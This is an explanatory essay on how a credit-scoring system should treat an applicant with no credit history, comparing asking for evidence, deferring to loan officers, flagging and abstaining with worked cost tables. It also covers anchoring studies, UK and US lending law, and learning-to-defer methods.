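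If reviewers are equally likely to be wrong about people who would repay and people who would default, a wrong decision costs on average:

W = 10p + 25(1 − p)

The table gives the expected cost of each option. Losing an applicant who drops out costs as much as refusing her.

| Option | Expected cost | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 25(1 − p) | 15.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
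| Refuse | 10p | 4.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Flag | 2 + 0.25W | 6.8 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| Defer | 2 + 0.20W | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Ask | 1 + 0.15(10p) + 0.85(0.10W) | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If p is 0.7, asking is clearly the cheapest option, and granting and refusing cost almost the same. A lender that could only grant or refuse would turn the nurse down at p = 0.71 and lend to her at p = 0.72, so her outcome would depend on a tiny difference in an estimate that the model bases on other people's credit histories.

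### When the lender cannot trust p

Suppose instead that the lender knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.9. It can then compare each option's highest cost within that range, shown in the last column, and choose the option with the lowest figure. Decision theorists call this the minimax rule. Asking is again the best option, because its cost barely changes with p. The lender would decide based on the nurse's reply, so it would not need a good estimate of p in advance.

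This caution sometimes leads the lender to ask when granting would have a lower expected loss. That happens whenever p is above about 0.87, so if the true figure is 0.9, asking loses an extra 0.8. The lender should lend to an established borrower with a 95 percent chance of repaying, because many similar past cases support the estimate. No such cases support a 95 percent estimate for the nurse, so the lender should ask the nurse for evidence even though the estimate is the same.

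Asking remains the best choice in this example despite two objections a critic could raise. The first is that the range for p is a guess. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case losses would be 25 for granting, 10 for refusing and about 3.4 for asking. The second is that the minimax rule ignores how likely each value is. If every value between 0.4 and 0.9 were equally likely, the expected losses would be those at p = 0.65, where asking still has the lowest loss.

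Other assumptions matter more, including that the lender can assess a reply without a separate human review. If a reviewer had to read every reply at the usual cost of 2, asking would cost about 5.0 at p = 0.7, slightly more than deferring, though asking would still have the better worst case. If the replies also didn't reduce errors, asking would cost 6.2 and the lender should defer immediately. With the original numbers, asking stays cheaper than deferring at p = 0.7 until about 44 percent of applicants drop out.

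In the example, reviewers also have the same error rate on every file. In a randomized experiment in auto lending, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that human underwriters did about as well as an algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex or risky ones. A file with no domestic credit history is probably one of the harder ones. If reviewers were wrong about such files more than 34 percent of the time, deferring would cost more than refusing at p = 0.7.

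Some evidence supports asking before deferring. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record in a standard file.

### Abstaining costs whatever the default outcome costs

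The table has no row for abstaining because its cost is that of the default outcome. If the lender's model gives no score and no rule sends the file to a loan officer, the nurse's application eventually lapses and she gets no loan. Abstaining then has the same cost as refusing, 7.0 at p = 0.7 and up to 9.0 in the worst case.

A lender might not notice that its model was excluding every recent immigrant by abstaining on them, because the model could still have a very low selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases it decides.

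In other settings the default outcome favors the person. Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to check current benefit recipients for fraud. If the model abstains on an unfamiliar recipient and nobody acts, the payments continue. Any cost falls on the agency, and only if the recipient was not entitled to the money.

Institutions can often choose what happens by default when a model's prediction is uncertain. In the content moderation case that Sargeant and colleagues discuss, posts with uncertain predictions stay suspended until a human reviews them, which silences their creators and can cost them income. A platform could leave the posts up until a moderator acts, though this would be worse for other users if a post contained a threat. A lender can hardly grant every loan that its model cannot assess, but it could offer a small starter loan by default, which would limit the loss for both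 lender and applicant.

### The right to be an exception

A lender using a cost table can refuse the nurse whenever refusing costs it little enough. Cen and Raghavan argue that the lender owes her some care regardless of that cost. In their view, a decision-maker should not presume that a data-driven rule suits a particular person. Before using the rule to harm someone, it must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the greater the harm, the more care it must take.

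They compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because courts had to consider the individual offender first. For data-driven rules, they propose weighing three things:

- Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account.
- Uncertainty is what remains unknown, whether from lack of knowledge or from chance.
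- Harm determines how much individualization and certainty the decision needs. If the uncertainty is too great for the harm at stake, the decision-maker should choose the less harmful option.

Their extreme example is a rule that decides at birth whether to confine someone for life, based on a prediction that the person will commit murder. No amount of information available at birth could justify this.

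Whether a decision respects the right doesn't depend on whether it turns out to be correct, so even a careful decision that respects it can be mistaken. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that flips a coin in a high-stakes case, which would be unacceptable even for the people it happened to judge correctly. This distinction helps people like the nurse, because an applicant who is refused a loan can never prove that she would have repaid it.

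The right does not entitle the nurse to a loan, and it does not let everyone who dislikes a decision claim to be an exception. The instruction to choose the less harmful option is less clear in lending than in sentencing, because a refusal might harm her, but so might a loan she cannot repay. When both outcomes could do serious harm, the right seems to support gathering more evidence rather than granting the loan.

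One objection is that individual attention costs too much. Cen and Raghavan reply that low-stakes decisions need only a cursory check, and they allow cost as a defense. They suggest a procedure modeled on US employment discrimination law. The applicant first shows that the lender neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The lender can answer that doing better would take significant resources or disproportionately harm others. The applicant can then propose an alternative that avoids those problems, which for the nurse might be a request for payslips and a foreign credit report. This reply works well when the lender can cheaply identify unfamiliar applicants, but less well when it relies on a weak detector, because most of the people flagged for extra attention will be familiar.

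Another objection is that a fixed rule treats identical records identically, while human judgment varies and also relies on generalizations. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Small decision trees using facts such as age and pending cases reproduced individual magistrates' decisions with 75 to 100 percent accuracy. On similar cases, magistrates agreed with their colleagues about 55 percent of the time and with their own other rulings 76 percent of the time. Deferring the nurse's case might therefore replace one crude rule with another that depends on which officer is on duty.

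The evidence that magistrates follow simple rules is weaker than those accuracies suggest. The researchers left out the decisions that none of their good models could explain, which made up 2 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the magistrate. Magistrates also denied release on a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, so a rule that always predicted denial would also have done well.

Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of the unexplained decisions by hand and traced every one in it to errors in the data, charges outside the county, or details of the case that the dataset lacked. Some of the apparent inconsistency came from magistrates using facts that no model had, which helps answer the objection. This is also a reason to give a reviewer new evidence about the nurse, since an officer who sees only her blank credit file has little to add.

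Cen and Raghavan add that human mistakes vary from person to person. An applicant whom one loan officer turns down may convince another, but if many lenders use the same model, they may all reject her. Disagreement between reviewers can therefore help loan applicants as well as hurt them, though a defendant at a bail hearing cannot try another magistrate as freely.

### Withholding a score or showing it with a warning

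If the lender defers the nurse's case, it must decide whether the loan officer should see the model's score. Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding uncertain scores (selective abstention) with showing them alongside their low confidence (selective friction). Under both policies, the officer sees only the prediction when confidence is above the threshold. A model that gave the nurse a 95 percent chance of repaying would probably trigger neither policy, so the lender would need a separate trigger, such as a check for missing credit files.

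Their credit case considers what an officer might do with a low-confidence prediction:

| Model's prediction | Officer's decision | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuse | The officer relied too much on a prediction based on sparse or biased data |
| Low risk | Refuse | The officer had information the model lacked, was prejudiced or distrusted algorithms |
| Low risk | Grant | The officer judged well or relied too much on the model, and a later default would hurt both sides |
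| High risk | Grant | The officer corrected the model's mistake or overrode it without good reason |

Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing the score, because it gives the officer more information and encourages caution. But they acknowledge that overrides often fail. In research they cite, a small minority of decision-makers improved on the model, while most overrides either did no better than random or favored people who were already advantaged.

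The main counter-argument is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed cases alone and then again with AI advice. In their final assessments, they gave the advice a weight of about one half, slightly less than they gave their own first judgment. They moved toward the AI whether or not this made them more accurate, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect. With equal weights, a loan officer who would have put the nurse's chance of repaying at 60 percent but saw a score of 95 percent would end up near 78 percent.

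A large field experiment found much less influence. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models for a selective US university and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applicants. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, and officers admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so the higher score could still have increased an applicant's chances by a quarter. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and a loan officer with less information about an applicant might rely more on the score.

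Two experiments directly tested withholding a model's prediction. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to find animals in difficult wildlife photos on which a model had deferred. Participants were right 58.4 percent of the time with no information about the model, and 61.9 percent when they learned only that it had deferred. When they also saw its prediction, which is equivalent to flagging, they were right about 59 percent of the time, judging from the averages in the paper. The model was right about only half of these photos, so its predictions were of little help. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for other datasets or for experts.

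Withholding predictions had a side effect in one study. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 doctors and other clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The table shows their results on the diagnoses the AI mostly got wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Treated unnecessarily | Failed to treat |
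|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, although all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. A loan officer could similarly take a missing score as a bad sign. The experiment did not include predictions shown with a warning, so we cannot tell from it whether a flag would have worked better.

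What the officer sees besides the score may matter as much. In an interview with ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan officers saw the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. These officers did not override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The gains came from cases in which the algorithm's reasons looked inconsistent. A warning that every past borrower had a credit file would probably help the nurse's loan officer more than a low confidence number.

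In the cost table, flagging is worse than deferring only because reviewers who see the flagged score are wrong 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for reviewers who don't see it. If a lender's own tests showed that reviewers were wrong less often when they saw the score, the lender should show it.

### Discrimination law in the UK

Sargeant and colleagues also ask whether either policy could be illegal under the UK's Equality Act 2010, which covers financial services. The Act protects characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. Race includes nationality, but being a recent immigrant is not itself a protected characteristic.

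Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic or a close proxy for it. With narrow exceptions, the lender cannot justify it, and good intentions are no defense. Delay and extra scrutiny can count as less favorable treatment, so sending someone to manual review might be enough. The nurse would have difficulty showing that having no credit file is a close proxy, because courts have traditionally required an exact correspondence between the proxy and the characteristic, and some British citizens also have no credit file.

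Indirect discrimination is easier to establish. The claimant must show that a rule applied to everyone, such as a confidence threshold, puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The lender can then defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as accurate lending. That defense fails if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same aim.

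Sargeant and colleagues think that withholding scores would probably fail this test, because the lender could show them with a warning instead. But their argument depends on warnings being less harmful to the protected group, and the experiments on anchoring leave that open. Sargeant and colleagues accept that showing scores with a warning could also be unlawful, and that evidence would have to settle whether human review helps or harms a protected group in a given case. A court might also consider whether the lender could ask for more evidence instead, although this too puts an extra burden on the people asked.

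A lender might want to set a separate threshold for each nationality to equalize error rates or abstention rates, but Sargeant and colleagues warn that this may itself legally be direct discrimination.

One part of their legal analysis is out of date. When they wrote, Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited fully automated decisions with significant effects, apart from three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes as more permissive and based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, when, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions came into force. A UK lender now has more freedom to automate its decision about the nurse, but the Equality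 Act still applies.

### A decision procedure

An institution could put these considerations in the following order.

1. Before using the evaluator, find out what happens to a person if it gives no answer and nobody acts. If the default outcome is a refusal, as in lending, do not let any case end with the evaluator abstaining.
2. Check each raw record for missing fields, values outside the training range and failures to meet the training data's inclusion criteria. With a language model, check whether the file contains evidence on each criterion. If a record passes, use the score and the ordinary confidence threshold. The nurse's record fails.
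3. For an unfamiliar person, replace the model's probability with a plausible range. If granting or refusing is the cheapest option across the whole range, do that. An applicant with savings worth a hundred times the loan would get it at this step. The nurse's range of 0.4 to 0.9 is too wide to settle her case.
4. If the person could supply evidence that might change the decision, and the likely benefit exceeds the cost of asking, ask for it. The lender would ask the nurse for her payslips and a credit report from her home country.
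5. If the reply does not settle the matter, or there is nothing useful to ask for, defer to a reviewer who can see all the evidence. Explain why the case is unusual, and make clear that a missing score is not a bad sign. Show the score with a flag only if tests have found that reviewers decide better with it.
6. If no reviewer is available, choose the final decision with the lower worst-case cost. For the nurse this would be a refusal, at 9 against 15 for granting. The lender should tell her that the reason was missing evidence, so that she can apply again with more.

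## Asking the person for other evidence

Asking the nurse for more evidence is worthwhile if her reply could change the lender's decision and the improvement would justify the cost and delay. Software can estimate this for familiar applicants, but its estimates for the nurse are based on little data, and the lender's model may have no field for what she sends. Bank-account records can partly replace a credit file, though the main American test of them included very few people without a credit file.

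### The value of information

The value of information is the expected cost of deciding now, minus the expected cost of deciding after seeing the evidence, minus the cost of getting it:

V = min_a E[C(a)] − E_e[ min_a E[C(a) | e] ] − c

Here a is a decision, C(a) is its cost, e is the evidence and c is the cost of getting it. With the figures from the earlier cost table and a 70 percent chance that the nurse would repay, refusing has the lowest expected cost of any immediate decision, at 7.0. If she were certain to reply, and the lender were then wrong 10 percent of the time, the expected cost would fall to 1.45. Asking costs 1, so V is 4.55. Allowing for the 15 percent of applicants who drop out lowers V to about 3.7.

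Evidence helps with a decision only if it could change it. If a document could only move an estimate from 90 percent to 95 or 85, the lender would grant the loan either way, because both are above the cutoff of about 71 percent.

Even a document that showed for certain whether someone would repay could save the lender no more than the expected cost of the best immediate decision. For an established borrower with a 95 percent chance of repaying, that cost is 1.25. Asking for the document would cost about 2.4, made up of 1 for the request and about 1.4 in lost applicants, so the lender should grant the loan without asking.

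### Choosing what to ask for

Active feature acquisition is a family of methods for choosing which missing items to request. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe it as acquiring features one after another for each case, trading predictive performance against cost. A simple version works as follows:

1. For each missing item, estimate how likely each possible value is, given what the record already shows.
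2. For each value, work out the new chance of repayment and the cheapest decision.
3. Average the costs of those decisions. The item's benefit is the amount by which this average falls below the current cost.
4. Divide each benefit by the cost of getting the item, and request the item with the highest ratio.
5. Update the record and repeat, stopping when no item's benefit exceeds its cost.

In symbols, the benefit of item i is:

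B_i = L(x_S) − Σ_v P(x_i = v | x_S) · L(x_S, x_i = v)

where x_S is the set of items already known and L is the expected cost of the cheapest decision. The table applies this to the nurse, again with a 70 percent chance of repayment and invented figures.

| Item | Favorable if she would repay | Favorable if she would default | Benefit | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statements | 80% | 30% | 3.35 | 1 | 3.4 |
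| Foreign credit report | 90% | 10% | 5.55 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Employer's letter | 98% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The lender asks for bank statements first. Favorable statements raise her chance of repaying to 86 percent. Assuming that errors in the two documents are independent, the foreign report would then save 2.3 but cost 3, so the lender grants the loan without it. Unfavorable statements lower her chance to 40 percent. The report would then save 2.1, which is also less than it costs, so the lender refuses the loan without requesting it.

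This plan has a higher total expected cost (4.65) than requesting only the foreign credit report (4.45). In *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition*, Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticize a common method for being similarly short-sighted, because it always picks the item expected to reveal the most about the outcome on its own. Their alternative considers many possible values of the unseen items together.

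Choosing one item at a time can also miss evidence that is useful only in combination, as Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025) point out in *Information Templates*. Suppose the nurse's foreign credit report is in her maiden name. The report is useless without her marriage certificate, and the certificate alone contains no information about repayment, so choosing one item at a time might lead the evaluator to request neither. Huang and colleagues' method learns a small library of feature sets, each containing features that are informative together. A lender could do something similar by hand, requesting both documents at once.

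### Why the estimates are weakest for unfamiliar people

The first two steps rely on probabilities estimated from past cases. *AFABench* (2025), a framework for comparing these methods, assumes that records and outcomes come from one joint distribution, p(x, y). The nurse comes from a different distribution. No past borrower had a blank credit file like the nurse's, so the lender has no data on what good bank statements indicate about such an applicant.

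The software could also ask for something that does not exist. Domestic credit history was probably one of the most informative fields for past borrowers. If the software treats the nurse's blank fields as items it has not yet collected, it may ask for them first. A developer needs to record whether a field is blank because nobody has asked or because there is nothing to report.

A foreign credit report is not a field in the training data, so the software cannot choose it until someone adds it by hand and guesses how informative it is. The guess can be rough because, with the table's costs, the report is worth requesting if the lender would be wrong less than about 28 percent of the time after reading it.

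### Evidence with nowhere to go

A trained model has fixed inputs, which Cen and Raghavan identify as one source of exceptions. If the nurse sends a foreign credit report or a letter from her employer, the lender's model cannot use it.

The lender has no data showing that a year of credit history abroad predicts repayment as well as a domestic one. If a loan officer entered the applicant's years of foreign credit history in the domestic field, the model would treat the two as equivalent. Her record would pass every check for unusual values, and the model would return an ordinary score.

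The lender could instead use a second model trained on a kind of data that the nurse does have, such as bank records. This is the only option that ties the new evidence directly to known repayment outcomes, but the second model, like the first, accepts only a fixed set of inputs. A language model or a loan officer can read almost any document, but may have little information about how well people with similar documents repaid their loans.

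### Thin files and noisy scores

In the CFPB's count for December 2020, the latest official one, 12.5 percent of American adults had no credit score. This includes 5.9 percent of adults whose records showed no recent activity and 3.9 percent whose records contained too little information. The CFPB has since lowered an older estimate of the number of adults without a record in 2010 from 26 million to 13.5 million.

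Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found little sign that a better model could get more information from a thin credit file. They used the credit reports of 50 million Americans to test how well a common credit score predicted default in the two years after a mortgage application. For rejected applicants, they checked for defaults on other loans, such as credit cards.

The score's AUROC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants.

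Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. Fitting a separate model for each group, or giving the smaller group more weight, barely changed these gaps. Differences in what the files contained, such as the number of accounts and past defaults, explained about half of the gaps.

Their model of a mortgage lender shows how a noisy score hurts good borrowers. If the score is the lender's only information about the individual, the lender's estimate of the applicant's risk is:

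x = (h·s + h₀·μ) / (h + h₀)

Here s is the risk indicated by the score, μ is the average risk in the applicant's group, h is the score's precision (one divided by the variance of its noise), and h₀ is larger when members of the group are more alike. A noisy score has a small h, so the estimate stays close to the group average, however low the applicant's own risk is.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise's standard deviation is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, which makes h about a fifth as large. If h equals h₀ for other applicants, their scores get half the weight, while the scores of minority applicants with the same h₀ get only about a sixth. The nurse has no score, so h is zero and the lender relies on the average for people like her, which it does not know either. A foreign credit report would add a second signal to the formula.

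"How Costly Is Noise?" calculates that making credit scores equally precise across groups would reduce the gaps in approval rates by about half. However, extra data does not always help, since adding data on payday loans did not make the scores more equal in accuracy. The paper suggests that some of the remaining gap may come from less stable incomes, which no additional document would fix.

### Bank and shopping records

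*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the nonprofit research center FinRegLab, tested bank-account data as a way to predict whether people who opened new credit accounts in 2018 and 2019 would have a serious delinquency, bankruptcy or similar outcome within a year. The table gives the AUC for a traditional credit score and for four boosted tree models.

| Information used | AUC |
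|---|---|
| Bank-account data only | 0.799 |
| Traditional credit score | 0.866 |
| Credit score and bank-account data | 0.872 |
| Detailed credit report | 0.883 |
| Detailed credit report and bank-account data | 0.885 |

Bank data add little for people who already have a good credit file. But bank data alone still predict default fairly well, which matters more for the nurse. Their AUC of 0.799 is higher than the 0.72 Blattner and Nelson found for thin files, but the two studies covered different people and loans, so the figures are not directly comparable.

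The test also provides little evidence about people without a credit file. The data included only about 2,000 people without a standard credit score and 3,000 who had a score but no more than two accounts, so Zhao and Cochran did not report results for either group. Everyone in the data had obtained a loan, so the data excluded applicants whom every lender refused. Zhao and Cochran believe that bank data would have helped more in a sample with more people who had thin credit files, but say they cannot be sure.

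One estimate that lenders could use bank data to assess 18 to 40 million American adults without credit scores relies on the CFPB's old percentages. The upper figure exceeds the corrected count of 32 million adults without scores.

The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) lists bank-account measures that correspond to parts of a credit score. Overdrafts stand in for missed payments. Regular deposits and average balances stand in for amounts owed, and the account's age stands in for the length of credit history. The nurse would do well on deposits, but her American bank account is at most eight months old. Some of Zhao and Cochran's measures cover a full year, so she could be an unfamiliar person for the second model too. The lender should run the same checks on her bank record as on her credit record.

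Researchers have also tried shopping data. According to the Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame, using retail purchase records raised credit card approval rates for applicants with no credit history from 16 percent to as much as 48 percent. Rice Business reports that, with approval rates held constant, using retail data reduced defaults among first-time borrowers from 4.74 to 3.31 percent.

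Open Banking Expo reports that a model for 146,000 first-time borrowers in Mexico used data from a delivery app and reached an AUC of 0.796. Its most important inputs included the borrower's device type and email provider. The Federal Reserve article warns that non-financial data like these may have no obvious connection to creditworthiness. A lender would struggle to explain to the nurse why her email provider lowered her score.

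### Language models that ask questions

A language model can suggest evidence that no past borrower supplied, such as a foreign credit report. To do this well, it has to work out why it cannot evaluate the applicant.

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained models to give that reason in an assistant for online merchants. A coordinating model passes each merchant's request to a smaller specialist model. If the specialist cannot handle the request, it returns one of four reasons with a short explanation, and the coordinator can then ask the merchant a question or try another specialist. The reasons carry over to lending:

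- The request is ambiguous, for example because the nurse has not said which loan she wants.
- The request is clear but information is missing, such as her repayment record abroad.
- The model lacks a capability it needs, such as a way to use a foreign credit report.
- The request belongs elsewhere, perhaps with a loan officer.

The training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5 to 78.9 percent. The specialists should have declined only 476 of the 4,000 test requests, so the overall figure does not show how often they identified the right missing item.

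Xie and colleagues also tested whether larger language models could sort requests into these categories. Four models agreed with human labels 88 to 90 percent of the time. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had revised the models' instructions using what appear to be the same 1,202 examples used in the test.

Xie and colleagues cite ConfuseBench, a 2025 benchmark on which language models struggled to identify the cause of their uncertainty. They also describe two training methods. *Learning to Clarify* (2025) teaches models when to ask what the user means instead of guessing, and *Abstain-R1* rewards models for asking useful follow-up questions as well as for abstaining.

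Until models are better at this, a lender could list acceptable documents for each criterion and have the model check only which criteria lack evidence. The nurse's file has nothing on repaying debts, so the software would request a foreign credit report or a letter from her bank abroad. The model could still propose other documents, and a loan officer would decide whether to request them.

### Requests and refusals under US law

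In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives lenders a formal way to ask for missing information. If an application lacks information the applicant can provide, the lender has 30 days to send either a notice of incompleteness or a notice of its decision, which is called an adverse action notice if the lender refuses the loan.

| | Notice of incompleteness | Adverse action notice |
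|---|---|---|
| What it says | What information the lender needs, a reasonable deadline, and a warning that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application | That the lender has refused, and the specific reasons or how to request them |
| What happens next | If the applicant replies in time, the lender must make a decision and notify her | The applicant usually has to apply again |
| What the nurse might read | "Please send a credit report from your home country by June 30" | "No credit file" |

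Zhao and Cochran note that lenders must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The nurse would therefore learn from an adverse action notice what counted against her, but not necessarily what evidence would help.

Regulation B lets the lender choose between the two notices. But if the lender has enough information to decide and refuses the applicant, the official commentary does not allow it to give "incomplete application" as the reason. A lender that scored the nurse despite her blank file and then refused her would have to give the real reason.

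The regulation also lets her volunteer evidence. If a lender considers her credit history, it must also consider, at her request, information indicating that this history does not accurately reflect her creditworthiness. A lender that relied entirely on a model with fixed inputs could not do this.

### Delay, privacy and drop-out

Asking helps only the applicants who reply. If a fraction d of them drop out, the cost table's figures for a 70 percent chance of repayment give:

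cost of asking = 1 + 7d + 1.45(1 − d) = 2.45 + 5.55d

Setting this equal to 4.9, the cost of deferring, gives the drop-out limit of about 44 percent mentioned earlier. The limit is lower for applicants who are more likely to repay, because losing them costs more. For applicants with a 90 percent chance of repaying, asking costs less than deferring only if fewer than about 27 percent drop out.

Repeated requests use up this margin quickly. If 15 percent of the remaining applicants drop out at each request, 28 percent will have left after two requests and 48 percent after four. This is a strong reason to ask for everything in one message, even if some of it turns out to be unnecessary.

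The calculation treats everyone who drops out as a refusal. If the lender instead sent their files to a reviewer, asking would cost less than immediate deferral as long as fewer than about 71 percent of people failed to reply. Sending the files to a reviewer works only if those people still want the loan. The reviewer should also treat silence as missing evidence rather than a bad sign, since a nurse on night shifts may have missed the deadline.

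Reviewing documents by hand takes time, and delay can make a loan useless to someone with an urgent bill. It is also expensive. According to the Federal Reserve article, a $500 loan repaid in three installments at a 36 percent annual rate earns a lender about $30, too little to pay for much manual review. Automated access to a bank account is faster and costs less, but it can expose every purchase the applicant has made. Zhao and Cochran's data provider sorted transactions into 64 categories, including salary, rent and loan payments.

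A lender can reduce the intrusion by asking for summary figures, such as average balances, regular deposits and overdrafts, instead of individual transactions. Applicants who need a loan may feel they can't refuse to share their bank records, so the lender should also accept a less revealing alternative where one exists. For the nurse, a foreign credit report might show how she repaid past loans without showing where she shops.

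## Deferring to a human reviewer

If the nurse's documents don't settle her application, or the lender's model can't use them, the lender can pass her file to a loan officer. Software can learn which cases to pass on by comparing its mistakes with the officer's, but it can't learn this for people missing from its data. Reviewers also vary a lot in how well they decide. In a study of American bail decisions, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and a few did better.

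### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold picks out the cases on which a model is unsure, whether or not a human would do any better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the system to take the human's accuracy into account as well, which they call learning to defer. The system pays for its own error when it answers, and for the human's error when it defers:

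L = E[ (1 − r(X)) · 1{h(X) ≠ Y} + r(X) · (α · 1{M ≠ Y} + β) ]

Here h(X) is the model's answer, M is the human's decision and Y is the right answer. r(X) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The weight α and the penalty β for using the human's time come from *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). Earlier work often set α to 1 and β to 0.

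To minimize this loss, the system should defer on a record x whenever:

P(model wrong | x) > α · P(human wrong | x) + β

If the human is equally accurate on every case, the right-hand side is a constant and the formula becomes Chow's rule. The two rules differ when the human is more accurate on some cases than others. The table compares the rules for two invented applicants, with α = 1 and β = 0.02.

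| Applicant | Model's error rate | Officer's error rate | Defer if the model's error rate is above 20% | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal worker whose income depends on the weather | 30% | 35% | Defer | Answer |
| Shop owner with complicated accounts | 15% | 5% | Answer | Defer |

Under each rule, the officer reviews one of the two applicants. With the threshold, the officer reviews the seasonal worker, whose future the officer can't predict either, and the expected number of errors across both applicants is 0.50. With learning to defer, the officer reviews the shop owner, whose accounts the officer can interpret, and the expected number falls to 0.35.

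Madras and colleagues tested the idea with three types of simulated decision-maker. In one comparison, the system that learned to defer was more accurate than one that deferred when its confidence was low, whatever share of cases it passed on. The best versions also beat either the decision-maker or an ordinary model working alone.

The loss above is hard to minimize directly, because it jumps between fixed values instead of changing smoothly as the model improves. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth one that needs only samples of the human's past decisions. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer a share s, the shares add up to 1, and the loss on one past case is:

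−log s_Y − 1{M = Y} · log s_defer

The first term rewards the model for putting weight on the right outcome. The second rewards it for putting weight on "defer", but only if the human got that case right. If outcome k has probability p_k and the human is right with probability q, the weights that minimize the average loss are p_k/(1 + q) for each outcome and q/(1 + q) for deferring. So "defer" gets the largest weight exactly when q is greater than every p_k. For an applicant with an 85 percent chance of repaying and an officer who is right 95 percent of the time, "repay" gets 0.44, "default" 0.08 and "defer" 0.49, so the system defers. The word "consistent" in the paper's title means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the smooth loss also minimizes the original one.

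### Why the learned rule can fail the nurse

A deferral rule needs estimates of how likely the model and the officer each are to be right about the nurse, and the lender has no data for either. If the model gives her a 95 percent chance of repaying, and officers have been right about 90 percent of established borrowers with similar salaries, the rule will let the model answer, even though both figures are guesses based on other people.

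The training data also lack repayment outcomes for applicants whom the lender's officers refused, so the lender can't tell whether those refusals were right. If the officers refused every recent immigrant, the lender has no data on how well they judge this group.

The officers' past decisions may also poorly predict how they will decide deferred cases. Jabbour and colleagues point out that simulations of these systems usually assume that people told that the AI has abstained will decide as they would have without any AI. The clinicians in their own study did worse after such a message. A rule fitted to officers' unaided decisions would overestimate how well they do on deferred cases.

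A lender should therefore not leave the nurse's case to a learned rule. The simple checks on the raw record can come first and send her to the "ask" and "defer" steps. The learned rule can then sort the familiar applicants who pass those checks.

### How accurate the officer has to be

With the figures from the earlier cost table, deferring costs 2 + eW if officers are wrong at a rate e, where W = 10p + 25(1 − p). It is better than deciding immediately only if e is below:

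e* = (cost of the cheapest immediate decision − 2) / W

| Chance of repaying | Cheapest immediate decision | Its cost | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Refuse | 4.0 | 11% |
| 0.7 | Refuse | 7.0 | 34% |
| 0.9 | Grant | 2.5 | 4% |

Deferring can be worthwhile even if officers are wrong about a third of the time when granting and refusing are almost equally good, but officers must rarely be wrong when one option is clearly better. If the lender knows only that the nurse's chance of repaying is between 0.4 and 0.9, it can compare worst-case costs instead. Refusing costs up to 9.0 and deferring costs up to 2 + 19e, where e is the officers' error rate, so deferring has the lower worst-case cost if officers are wrong less than about 37 percent of the time.

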